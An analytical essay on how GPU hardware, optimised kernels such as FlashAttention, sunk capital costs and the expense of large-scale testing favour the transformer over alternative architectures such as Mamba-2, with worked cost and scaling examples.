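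- **Changes in hardware.** If the ranking of methods changes when a new kind of chip arrives, falling costs alone are not a sufficient explanation. In translation, n-gram models kept improving with scale, much as Sutton would expect, until neural networks trained on GPUs displaced them. Both methods were general and could use more data. But neural networks may also have been better at learning from it, so this case supports Hooker without ruling Sutton out.

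Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Fishman and Hancox-Li go further and say that the only way to find out whether alternatives would work better is to invest similar time and energy in them. Smaller comparisons can at least show which alternatives deserve such a trial.

### How success changes the tests

Hardware is only one reason early success can last. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that when a type of model becomes popular, researchers also change how they judge models. If one type works best with little data and another works best with a lot, the choice of how much data to use in the comparison largely determines which type wins.

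Dotan and Milli's example is ImageNet, a competition in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. In 2010 and 2011 nobody entered a deep network, and the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 a deep convolutional network called AlexNet got 16.4%, about ten percentage points better than the runner-up. By 2014 nearly every entry was a deep network. But deep networks had already won four smaller computer-vision contests in 2011 and 2012, and those wins caused far less excitement. Dotan and Milli think the size of ImageNet made the difference. Its 2010 competition used about 1.46 million images, compared with fewer than 20,000 in the established rival contest. AlexNet's victory persuaded people that progress would come from large datasets and more computation, the conditions in which deep learning does best.

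These standards also involve social and political choices. Training that needs expensive chips gives rich companies an advantage and uses a lot of energy, and training that needs huge datasets encourages companies to collect personal information. Judging models mainly by accuracy also favours deep learning over methods that are easier to interpret. Dotan and Milli make a good case that no comparison is completely neutral. This does not mean that the field chose badly, because people who want accurate image recognition have a good reason to test for accuracy, and AlexNet was much more accurate.

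Fishman and Hancox-Li apply path dependence to the whole field. Researchers who stay with neural networks have better software, years of practical intuition about how to make them work, and a large community that rewards new results. Each decision to keep using the familiar method makes it easier to use again. Someone developing a Bayesian image classifier, which would reason explicitly with probabilities, takes the usual risk that the idea is bad and must also do without most of this support. Together these disadvantages make it very hard to switch methods.

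They also call the field's path "in many senses arbitrary", but their evidence for this is weaker. They cite metric learning, the study of how to measure similarity between examples, where ten years of apparent progress almost disappeared after an adjustment for increased computation. They also cite work on ResNets, an older type of convolutional network. When researchers added some of the design improvements that had come with vision transformers, ResNets became competitive with them on large image datasets. These examples show that people can mistake extra computation or careful engineering for a better basic design. The ResNet result also fits poorly with a simple reading of Sutton, since convolutional networks have assumptions about images built in. But if two designs perform equally well, that suggests the choice between them did not harm accuracy. Fishman and Hancox-Li also see benefits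 in a shared design, because researchers can read work from other fields and borrow its techniques.

*The Giant Hippocampus*, published in July 2026 by the independent researcher Jaeho Seol, restates the argument more strongly. Seol says that AI has become a "structural monoculture", in which developers use nearly the same transformer for text, images and sound. He blames the economics of GPUs. Transformers ran well on them, which drew investment and led to better tools, and these made transformers still more attractive. Seol thinks this was a mistake because the brain uses differently structured regions for different tasks.

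The published results he cites support part of this. Developers have reused the transformer across all three kinds of data by cutting images and sound into pieces and treating the pieces like tokens. The original vision transformer did worse than good convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, and needed much larger datasets to compete. So a built-in assumption about images can reduce the data a model needs. But Sutton could cite the same result, because the more general design caught up once it had enough examples.

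The claim that GPUs caused the monoculture has weaker support. Convolutional networks were also very successful on GPUs, so running well on GPUs does not explain why transformers spread into image recognition. Seol would need to show that GPUs favoured transformers over convolutional networks by enough to matter, but he describes a plausible feedback loop without measuring the advantage. He concedes that the hardware lottery does not prove that any alternative was superior.

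His comparison with the brain is also only suggestive. Seol likens the transformer to the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and proposes a system of differently structured modules in which the transformer handles only memory. But brains, as he notes, evolved under tight energy limits, and engineers with data centres face different ones. The brain's variety is a reason to try such a system, but finding out whether it would work better than one large transformer requires experiments that compare the two at the same cost.

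## How chips and model designs are fitted to each other

Chip makers add circuits for the operations that popular models use, and researchers rewrite their models to use the fastest circuits on the chip. A design that cannot use those circuits starts at a speed disadvantage, and the chips' published speeds give a rough estimate of its size.

### Matrix units and general-purpose units

Nvidia's A100, a GPU announced in 2020, contains 108 small processors. Each has general-purpose units, which can do any kind of arithmetic, and matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. A matrix unit can only multiply two small matrices and add the result to a third. For 16-bit numbers, Nvidia (2020) gives the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations a second on the matrix units and 78 trillion on the general-purpose units.

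Suppose a transformer needs 312 trillion operations for some job, all of them matrix multiplications. At peak speed the job takes one second. A rival design needs half as many operations, 156 trillion, but cannot use the chip's matrix units. Without them the chip's peak speed is 78 trillion operations per second, so the job takes two seconds. To match the transformer's time, the rival would have to do the job with 78 trillion operations, a quarter as many as the transformer.

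A design that can use the matrix units for part of its work runs faster. If the rival design ran two-thirds of its 156 trillion operations on the matrix units, that part would take a third of a second and the rest two-thirds of a second, so the design would take as long as the transformer.

The handicap has grown since the A100. Liao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *TC-GS*, list these peaks for three generations of Nvidia chips, to which the last column adds the break-even point:

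| Chip | General-purpose units (trillion operations a second) | Matrix units | Share of the operations at which a design without matrix units breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 | 31.4 | 125 | 25% |
| A100 | 78 | 312 | 25% |
| H100 | 96 | 800 | 12% |

On an H100, the rival would take about four times as long as the transformer, despite needing half the operations. The gap has probably not narrowed with Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that the matrix units of the B200, a Blackwell chip, are more than twice as fast as the H100's, while its other units improved more slowly or not at all.

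### Why peak speed needs large, regular matrices

These peaks assume that data arrives fast enough, which it often doesn't. The A100 can read 1,555 billion bytes a second from its main memory. To keep the matrix units busy, a program has to do about 200 operations for every byte it moves.

Matrix multiplication can manage this because it uses each number many times. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and moves about 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes. That is n/3 operations per byte, so the matrices need to be about 600 numbers wide. Adding two long lists of numbers, by contrast, takes only one operation for every six bytes moved. Memory traffic therefore limits the A100 to about 0.26 trillion additions a second, less than a thousandth of its peak.

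The matrices also have to divide evenly into blocks to run efficiently, because the matrix units work on blocks of fixed size. On Blackwell a block is typically 128 rows tall, so a matrix with 130 rows takes up two blocks, and nearly half of the work is wasted on empty rows.

Transformers also often run far below the chip's peak speed. When a model generates text for one user, it multiplies each large parameter matrix by a single token's vector, which takes about one operation per byte read from memory. This uses half a percent of the A100's matrix speed. Companies raise that share by processing many users' requests together, but Nvidia still describes this phase as limited by memory. The handicap in the worked example therefore applies mainly to training and to reading long prompts. For generating text, a design that moves less data could beat the transformer even without matrix units.

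### FlashAttention

Attention is a good example of how much a chip's speed depends on the program. For a text of 32,768 tokens, each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the operation) compares every token with every other, producing about 1.07 billion scores that take up 2.1 billion bytes as 16-bit numbers. A straightforward program writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to apply the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to combine the values. On an A100, these four transfers take at least 5.5 milliseconds, while the matrix multiplications take only 1.8 milliseconds at peak speed with vectors of the usual length, 128.

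FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids these trips. The program takes a block of queries and goes through the keys and values one block at a time. It computes the scores for each block in the chip's small, fast memory, uses them, and discards them, so it never holds the whole table of scores at once.

The softmax makes this difficult. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which isn't known until the last block is processed. Programs also subtract the row's largest score first to keep the numbers from becoming too big, and that score may be in the last block. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running maximum, a running total and a running output. If the maximum rises from 2 to 5, FlashAttention multiplies the earlier total and output by e⁻³, about 0.05. At the end it divides the output by the total. Apart from rounding,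 the result is the same as if the whole row had been processed at once.

Attention as Vaswani and colleagues defined it in 2017 became much faster without any change to the model, so an alternative design tested in 2023 had to beat the faster version.

### The exponential bottleneck

Engineers have had to repeat this work for new chips. Some of the H100's matrix instructions do not run on Blackwell, so FlashAttention-3, the version written for the H100, could not run there unchanged. Zadouri and colleagues also found that a different part of the calculation was slowest on Blackwell.

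Each of the B200's small processors can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, a ratio of 512 to 1. With vectors of length 128, attention needs 512 matrix operations and one exponential for every score, so the exponentials take as long as the matrix multiplication even though they are only about 0.2% of the operations. The H100's processors had the same exponential speed but half the matrix speed, so the exponentials took half as long as the matrix multiplication.

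Zadouri and colleagues dealt with this in several ways. Their program works on two blocks of queries in alternation, so that the matrix units process one while other units compute the softmax for the other. It also skips most of the rescaling by e⁻³ and the like, doing it only when the maximum rises a lot. And it computes some of the exponentials on general-purpose units that would otherwise be idle. To find 2^x (a power of e is easy to convert into a power of 2), the program splits x into a whole number n and a fraction f. Multiplying by 2ⁿ is trivial in binary, and for the fraction it uses a short polynomial:

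2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For f = 0.5 this gives 1.4141, while the true value is 1.4142. The finished program reached 71% of the B200's peak matrix speed and was up to 1.3 times as fast as the version of Nvidia's library it was tested against. According to a blog post on *FlashAttention-4*, Nvidia has since adopted many of the same techniques, and its library is now about as fast.

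In September 2026, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah) reported a smaller further gain in speed, averaging 7.3% over the same set of tests, though one of the four types of test became slightly slower. Faster matrix arithmetic makes the original problem worse. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) points out that Blackwell multiplies 4-bit numbers much faster than 16-bit ones, but that this does not speed up the softmax between the multiplications.

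Transformer developers get all this just by updating a library, while developers of another architecture would have to fund similar work themselves, perhaps again for each new chip.

### Chip makers follow the transformer

Nvidia then changed the hardware to compute exponentials faster. By its own figures, Blackwell Ultra, an updated Blackwell, computes twice as many per clock cycle as the original. Rubin, Blackwell's successor, computes twice as many as the original for 32-bit numbers and four times as many for 16-bit ones. Nvidia also says Rubin's matrix units do twice as much per cycle as Blackwell's. If that holds for 16-bit arithmetic, 16-bit exponentials would again take half as long as the matrix multiplication, as on the H100. Nvidia says server makers are now shipping Rubin systems.

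Hu (2026), in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, found the same imbalance in other functions that neural networks use, such as the sigmoid and tanh, which are also standard parts of an LSTM. Replacing them with short polynomials sped up complete training steps by 0.3% to 8.0%. Faster units for such functions should therefore help many kinds of network, not only transformers, although usually not by much.

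Another new feature of Rubin is more closely tied to attention. After computing the attention scores, the chip can keep two out of every four and skip the rest in both the softmax and the second matrix multiplication. Nvidia calls this safe but gives no accuracy results. A model without attention scores could not use the feature in this way.

Rubin and Blackwell remain programmable, but some start-ups specialise much further. Etched announced a chip in 2024 that runs only transformers, and Taalas builds the parameters of one model into the circuits, so a new model needs a new chip. These announcements show what some investors expect, but they do not establish that customers run many models on such chips.

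Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing in Computer Architecture Today, suggest that hardware is too specialised if it cannot adapt to new approaches. A chip designed to run only transformers could not adapt. Its buyers are relying on the architecture to last at least as long as the chip, and even a switch to hybrid models might prove them wrong. If such chips sold in large numbers, changing architecture would become more expensive, because their owners would need other chips to run anything else. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg note that most special-purpose machines in computing history failed because their markets were narrow and general-purpose chips kept improving.

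### Mamba-2: changing the model to suit the chip

Researchers working on alternatives can also change their designs to suit the chip. The best example is Mamba, a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Like a recurrent network, it carries a memory of fixed size from one token to the next. In simplified form:

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

Here x is the input, h the memory and y the output. The model computes a, B and C from the current token, and they control how much of the old memory to keep, what to store and what to read out. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows faster. But the original Mamba did not use the GPU's matrix units for this calculation, so it lost much of its advantage there.

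Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, solved this by restricting the model. In Mamba, each slot in the memory could fade at its own rate. In Mamba-2, all the slots in a head fade at the same rate, so a is a single number. Writing out the third output then gives:

y₃ = (C₃·B₃) x₃ + a₃ (C₃·B₂) x₂ + a₃a₂ (C₃·B₁) x₁

This looks very much like attention. C acts as the query, B as the key and x as the value, and the products of a's give older tokens less weight. Because there is no softmax, all the outputs can be computed together as one large matrix multiplication. This suits the chip, but the computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

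Dao and Gu combined the two forms. Their method cuts the text into chunks, uses matrix multiplication within each chunk, and passes the memory from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens needs 64 handovers instead of 4,096 steps. The number of operations is about the same, but nearly all of them run on the matrix units. This made the core of the model two to eight times as fast and allowed a memory at least eight times as large with little slowdown. The new core was faster than FlashAttention-2 for texts above roughly 2,000 tokens and six times as fast at 16,000.

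Large models also have to be split across several GPUs. Dao and Gu explain that a standard way of splitting transformers would have needed two rounds of communication per Mamba block, compared with one per transformer layer. Communication can already take 10–20% of the time spent training a large transformer, so they rearranged the block in Mamba-2 to need only one round. They describe the software and methods tailored to transformers as a major obstacle for new architectures.

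They acknowledge that the restriction slightly reduced what the model can express, but it does not seem to have hurt the results. A Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters did better on standard tests than Pythia-6.9B, a transformer more than twice its size trained on the same dataset. Pythia is not a very strong baseline, but in tests at several sizes Mamba-2 also did better than a stronger transformer recipe for a given amount of training time. These models were small by the standards of leading developers.

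Designs that use similar arithmetic can still differ in ways that matter to users, so the chip seems to tie developers more closely to matrix multiplication than to the transformer. Mamba-2 resembles the transformer in its arithmetic, and Dao and Gu even borrowed the idea of heads. But Mamba-2's memory still has a fixed size, which was the main reason for wanting an alternative. A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so it has more to read from memory as the text gets longer.

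However, Mamba-2 is a favourable case, because Dao and Gu found a mathematical connection that let them keep nearly everything they wanted. Researchers may drop an idea if a similar attempt fails, so the successful cases probably make the restriction look milder than it is.

### Is matrix multiplication general enough?

Some researchers would say the restriction hardly matters, because nearly any neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe this view but are more worried themselves. Researchers routinely convert other problems into matrix multiplication to use existing chips and software. If everyone uses the same hardware, ideas also compete on more equal terms and every improvement helps everybody.

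Work outside AI gives some support to this reply. Liao and colleagues studied a method of drawing three-dimensional scenes from millions of soft, overlapping blobs, for which existing programs left the matrix units idle. They wrote part of the opacity calculation for each blob at each pixel as the product of two lists of six numbers, one for the pixel and one for the blob. Stacking these lists into matrices made already optimised programs about twice as fast. The matrix units' 16-bit numbers at first produced enormous rounding errors, which Liao and colleagues fixed by measuring positions from a nearby point.

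A much better algorithm can also overcome the handicap of not using matrix multiplication. The H100's general-purpose units have about an eighth of the published peak speed of its matrix units, so a design that needs a hundredth of the operations could still run faster on them. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg give the example of k-d trees, which find similar items by ruling out whole groups at once instead of checking every item, and say the speed-up was comparable to decades of hardware progress. But new designs seldom start out a hundred times better. One that begins with a twofold advantage and might improve with years of work would run slower on today's chips and look like a failure.

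Some designs suit the matrix units badly whatever their developers do:

- **Irregular sparsity.** When developers prune a network, the A100 can double its matrix speed if they set exactly two in every four parameters to zero, but it gains nothing on the matrix units from zeros scattered at random. On the general-purpose units, a randomly thinned network would have to lose three-quarters of its parameters just to match the full network, and seven-eighths to match the approved pattern. Even that pattern gives less than the promised doubling in practice. Mozaffari (2026), in *Compression Trinity*, used patterns of this type to speed up training by at most 1.25 times.
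- **Branching networks.** In a tree-shaped layer, each token follows its own path and uses only a few of the parameters. Ten yes-or-no decisions are enough to choose among 1,024 branches. But neighbouring tokens may take different paths, so there is often no large matrix to multiply.
- **Spiking and other asynchronous networks.** Their neurons respond to separate events at unpredictable times. If the chip has to fetch a parameter from main memory for each event, an A100 can use about 0.8 trillion parameters a second. Its matrix units can use 156 trillion when they process large batches. The spiking network would have to use fewer than one in 200 of its parameters to keep up.

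The figure for spiking networks is a rough limit calculated from the A100's published speeds, and a program that kept parameters in the chip's fast memory could do better. These designs also have problems besides hardware. Mozaffari reports that removing half of a language model's parameters after training reduced its accuracy more than storing all of them with a quarter of the bits, so dense networks may prevail partly because they work better. A spiking network would get a fairer test on a chip built for it, but Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a coordination failure, much like the Dvorak keyboard's, that makes such tests rare.

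## Sunk costs, switching costs and the cost of proof at scale

Technology companies have already spent heavily on chips and data centres that suit large transformers, but that spending alone is no reason to keep training transformers. Consider a hypothetical company that has spent $10 billion on a data centre. Serving its customers with transformers will cost $5 billion a year. A new design on the same chips would do the job for $4 billion a year, after a one-off switching cost of $600 million. The company should switch, because even in the first year it would spend $4.6 billion instead of $5 billion. The $10 billion is gone whichever design it picks, so the size of that sum should not affect the decision.

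Past spending still affects the choice indirectly, because it leaves the company with equipment that is cheap to keep using. Suppose the new design needs different chips and would cost $1.5 billion a year, chips included. A transformer system would cost $3 billion a year, of which $2 billion is for chips and $1 billion for electricity and upkeep. A company starting from nothing should choose the new design. One that already owns the transformer's chips pays only the $1 billion in running costs, so it should keep using them until they wear out, unless it can rent them out for more than $500 million a year after running costs.

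The decision therefore depends partly on what others would pay for the old chips. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, distinguishes what a chip earns inside a business from what a buyer would pay for it, and notes that specialised equipment can sell for far less than it is worth to its owner because nobody else needs it. If one laboratory abandoned GPUs, it could rent them to competitors who still wanted them, but if every laboratory did so at once, there would be few buyers or renters left. Switching together therefore makes missing software and know-how cheaper to replace, but reduces what developers can recover from the chips they own.

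### What a switch would still cost

A laboratory that changed its architecture would have to pay for at least the following:

- Kernels for the new operations, and probably new versions for each generation of chips.
- A new training recipe. Someone has to find the right step size, batch size, starting values and so on, and the best settings for a transformer may be poor ones for another design.
- Serving software, which runs the finished model for customers. Programs for transformers reuse stored keys and values when several requests begin with the same text. A model with a fixed-size memory needs a different method, and immature software of this kind was one reason the Chinese company MiniMax gave for returning to full attention in 2025.
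- Skills, including the practical intuitions that Fishman and Hancox-Li mention.
- Delay, while all this is going on.

It is easy to underestimate how much the training recipe matters. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to improve the results of the Universal Transformer, a variant that applies the same block repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. With the standard settings, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the plain transformer after the same number of training steps. They tried 25 other configurations. Only two beat the variant's first result, and the better one reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the plain transformer's. The Universal Transformer may be a worse architecture, or it may need a configuration they didn't try.

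Researchers have misjudged methods for this reason before. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* recounts that plain gradient descent, an older optimiser, was long thought inherently worse than the standard one for training transformers. Later work with the right settings found only a very small gap. The paper also notes that researchers took years to work out how best to scale transformers, and that another architecture might need a similar effort.

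Delay sets a laboratory back because competitors keep scaling up. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so it doubles roughly every six months. A laboratory that released nothing new for six months would fall behind by about a factor of two, which would cancel a twofold gain in efficiency from a new design. A large laboratory can avoid most of this setback by developing the new design alongside the old one, but then it has to pay for two teams.

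### How much of the capital could serve another design

Companies now spend very large sums on data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, attributes about $220 billion of this to Amazon, whose spending has pushed its free cash flow over the past year down to minus $42.4 billion. Not all of the money goes on AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

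At the end of 2025, servers and network equipment made up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, and the rest was data-centre land, buildings and related assets, according to an Alphabet filing reproduced by edgar.tools (2026). If all four companies divided $730 billion in the same way, they would spend about $440 billion on servers and networks and $290 billion on sites. This estimate is rough because the 60% describes what Alphabet already owns, and this year's purchases may differ.

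The sites would serve almost any kind of computing. They are limited mainly by which chips they can power and cool, rather than by model design. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, older halls supply roughly 20 kilowatts to each rack, while a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws 120–140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Companies have to rebuild the older halls to install the new chips, even if they never change the model.

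How useful existing servers would be to a new design depends on its arithmetic. GPUs are programmable, and an A100 made in 2020 can run Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu published four years later. Nearly all of the $730 billion would be as useful as before for hybrid models and others that consist mainly of matrix multiplication. A design limited to a GPU's general-purpose units could use the same sites but would get about an eighth of the published peak speed from an H100. A spiking network that needed its own chips could reuse the sites and perhaps some of the network equipment. Only chips built solely for transformers tie their owners to that architecture.

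Chips also have a limited life, and companies spread the price of a server in their accounts over the years they expect to use it. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the periods from the latest annual reports: six years at Alphabet, five or six at Amazon, five to five and a half at Meta and two to six at Microsoft. These are estimates, and companies have revised them in opposite directions. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the estimated life of some equipment from six years to five, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year. Its reason, quoted in the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet, was an "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Meta lengthened the estimated life of most of its servers in the same month.

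The investor Michael Burry thinks these depreciation periods are too long and estimates that the largest companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. But the chips seem to last. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that cloud companies retired older Nvidia chips after seven to nine years, and that operators of one research cluster replaced fewer than 1% of their A100s and H100s a year. Tom's Hardware describes a customer of CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, that has contracted for A100s into 2029. The contract is weaker evidence of the chips' remaining usefulness than it first appears, partly because the old data halls cannot take anything newer.

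When a company's spending on chips grows fast, it can change hardware quickly even if chips last six years or more, because much of its stock is new. If spending rises by 80% a year and chips last six years, the latest year's purchases make up 46% of everything in use, measured by price. The company could therefore move nearly half of its stock to a different kind of chip in a year without scrapping anything that still works. That share shrinks as growth slows, and with constant spending it would be a sixth.

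### Why small tests can mislead

These costs would deter few developers if the gain from switching were large and certain. Usually it is uncertain, and the developer has to pay to find out. Suppose that design A is a transformer and design B a rival, and that their errors fall with training computation as follows:

error of A = C^−0.05

error of B = 1.2 × C^−0.06

C is the number of operations in units of 10^18, and "error" means the part of the loss that more training can remove. B starts 20% worse but improves faster.

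| Operations | Error of A | Error of B | B compared with A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 20% worse |
| 10^21 | 0.708 | 0.793 | 12% worse |
| 10^24 | 0.501 | 0.524 | 5% worse |
| 8.3 × 10^25 | 0.402 | 0.402 | equal |
| 10^27 | 0.355 | 0.346 | 2% better |

The two are equal when C^0.01 = 1.2, so C = 1.2^100, or about 83 million units. Small percentage differences in this table correspond to large differences in computation. B needs 6.6 times as much computation to match A's error at 10^21 operations, and most researchers would drop B at that scale. At 10^27 operations, A needs 1.65 times as much computation to match B's error.

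Suppose an H100 averages 320 trillion operations a second in training, well below its peak, and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^21 operations then costs less than $2,000, while a run at the crossing point costs about $144 million. Training both designs at that scale would cost nearly $290 million.

A cheaper approach is to train both designs at several small sizes, fit the curves and extrapolate. This works only if the exponents are estimated very accurately. If B's true exponent is 0.062 instead of 0.060, B overtakes A at 4 × 10^24 operations. If it is 0.058, B overtakes A only at 8 × 10^27, about 2,000 times as many. Small runs would have to distinguish these cases while the researchers were still learning how to tune B.

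### What comparisons across scales have found

Narang and colleagues asked why people had proposed so many changes to the transformer but adopted so few. They reimplemented several dozen in one codebase and trained them with the same settings, mostly at about 223 million parameters. Most didn't meaningfully improve the model. Those that did were mainly small adjustments, changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, and designs first developed in the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code for mistakes. Six replied, and all said it was correct.

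This counts against the idea that the transformer survived because nobody tried anything else. But the last group of successes is suspicious, since it suggests that a design's results depend on details of the code around it. Narang and colleagues argued that a really useful change should work without special tuning. That standard is reasonable for a small adjustment to a transformer but harder to defend for a very different design, because the shared settings had been chosen with transformers in mind.

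*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, using more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, and found that the best architecture changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the plain transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49), despite using somewhat more computation there. The plain transformer improved the most with size, though it was not the best at every size. Going from about 220 million to 740 million parameters improved its score on predicting text by 8.4%, compared with 2.7% for Performer, an early form of linear attention.

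Both studies are now dated because they used the older arrangement with a separate encoder and decoder, and they predate Mamba and the linear attention in current hybrids. Even a Google team could not tune everything well. Tay and colleagues warned readers not to judge the Switch Transformer, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token, by their largest version of it.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent have since repeated the exercise with newer ideas. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* compares a standard transformer of 1.2 billion parameters with 19 modified versions on 12 tests of language ability. The team first trained the standard model three times with different random starting points. Its average score varied between 48.2% and 48.5%, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little. Because testing 19 versions makes a chance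 success more likely, the team also used a stricter threshold for success. Two versions passed it, and the better one gained 0.9 percentage points. The other then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

Their results also complicate the worked example, which assumes that a lower loss means a better model. One version, Sigmoid Attention, had a loss only 2.4% higher than the standard model's but a test score 16 percentage points lower, a drop that a laboratory tracking only the loss would have missed.

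Zhao and colleagues needed about 16 hours on eight chips for each smaller run and three days on 16 chips for each larger one. The larger runs took about 10^21 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Design B still looks 12% worse at that budget. So the study is good evidence that most proposed changes do not help small models, but it could not have detected a design like B. It also tested only transformers.

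*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has the best evidence on whether designs like B exist. Its experiments reversed the main improvements of recent years one by one in small models. Together, these improvements had made training more efficient by a factor of less than ten. The paper then extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and added published estimates for changes it had not tested. At that scale, the total efficiency gain since the LSTM was about 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing a budget between parameters and data contributed another factor of 3.7. Nearly everything else helped by about the same factor at every size.

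If this is right, the transformer was a design whose main advantage showed only at scale. The paper points out that some designs might do worse than their rivals in small tests and better in large ones, though it does not identify any. The figure of 3,360 is uncertain, because the tested models had only 1.6 to 29 million parameters and a small error in an exponent would change it a great deal. The general claim that some designs show their main advantage only at scale is safer, and it implies that anyone without a large budget can neither use such a design nor discover it.

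### A laboratory's decision

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on computation. A proposed design would cut this by 20%, or $2 billion a year, if it worked at full scale. The laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that it would, and a convincing test would cost $300 million, roughly the price of the two large runs above. All these numbers are illustrative.

expected first-year saving = 0.1 × 0.2 × $10 billion = $200 million

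The test loses $100 million on average over the first year, so a laboratory that looks only one year ahead should decline it, even though the design might be worth $2 billion a year. If the saving lasted two years, the expected gain would be $400 million before the cost of switching. But by then competitors may have copied the design, or something better may have replaced it. A larger laboratory, spending $15 billion a year, would break even in the first year with the same chance of success and the same percentage saving.

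This calculation excludes competitors' gains. If five laboratories of this size could all use the result, the expected saving across the industry would be $1 billion, more than three times the cost of the test. But each would prefer that another laboratory pay for the test, as in Cowan's model of uncertain technologies.

A pilot study can make some ideas worth testing. Suppose a $20 million pilot passes every good design and a third of the bad ones. A design then passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4, and a design that passes has a 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 probability of being good. Its expected first-year saving is now $500 million, which justifies the $300 million test. After subtracting the cost of the pilot and any later test, the laboratory gains $60 million on average.

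But a pilot like this has to recognise good designs at small scale. If it wrongly rejects half of them, a design that passes has a probability of 0.05/0.35, or about 14%, of being good. The expected saving is then $286 million, which is less than the full test costs. A small pilot is most likely to reject designs that improve faster with scale, so a laboratory that makes each decision sensibly may still miss them for years.

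A design whose only advantage is safety saves no money, so the laboratory loses the whole $300 million it spends on the test, however likely the design is to work. A better pilot does not help. The test can pay for itself only if safety is worth money to the laboratory, for instance through liability for accidents, insurance premiums, or a rule that bars systems that nobody can inspect from a market. With the same 10% chance of success, safety would have to be worth $3 billion a year to the laboratory for the expected return to cover the cost of the test in the first year, and more if the safer design also performed worse, as interpretable models may. Some laboratories might run such a test anyway because their staff care about the result, but competition makes that expensive.

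### Converting trained models

Developers can sometimes avoid training a new design from scratch by taking a trained transformer, replacing some or all of its attention layers, and training the result to imitate the original. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

A good example is MOHAWK, from *Transformers to SSMs* (Bick et al., 2024). Attention and Mamba-2 both combine earlier tokens using a table of weights, and MOHAWK relies on this similarity. The first stage trains each new layer's table to closely match that of the attention layer it replaces. The second stage matches the layers' outputs. In the third, the developers copy over everything else, including the feed-forward layers, and train the whole model to reproduce the original transformer's predictions.

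*The Mamba in the Llama* (Junxiong Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a trained transformer's query, key and value parameters as starting values for the matching parts of Mamba layers, and kept some of the attention layers. *Jet-Nemotron* (Yuxian Gu and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) froze the feed-forward layers of a trained transformer, searched for the few places where full attention mattered most, and replaced nearly all the other attention layers with a new form of linear attention. It then trained the complete model further.

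| Converted model | Original | Tokens for the conversion | Tokens behind the original | Full-attention layers kept | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-Mamba (MOHAWK) | Phi-1.5 | 3 billion | 150 billion | None | 62.6% on average over six tests, against 64.9% |
| Best model in *The Mamba in the Llama* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20 billion | Over 15 trillion | Half | 7.35 out of 10 on a chat test, against 8.00 |
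| Jet-Nemotron-2B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 400 billion | Up to 18 trillion | Two | Similar to or better than other small transformers |

The conversions used at most about 2% of the original number of tokens. Quality fell somewhat in the first two, and it fell further in the second when Wang and colleagues removed more attention. Jet-Nemotron lost little or nothing on its reported tests and generated text about 47 times as fast as a comparable transformer with 64,000 tokens of context. It also used far more tokens than the other two, so part of its quality may come from the extra training.

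Conversion can change the laboratory's calculation. Suppose that half of the $10 billion is spent on running finished models, and that a conversion can test the new design for $30 million. A 0.1 probability of saving 20% on that half has an expected value of $100 million in the first year, so the test is easily worth doing. Conversion doesn't reduce the other half of the spending, because the laboratory still has to train a transformer first. A converted model also doesn't show how well the new design would learn from scratch, which is what matters for a design like B.

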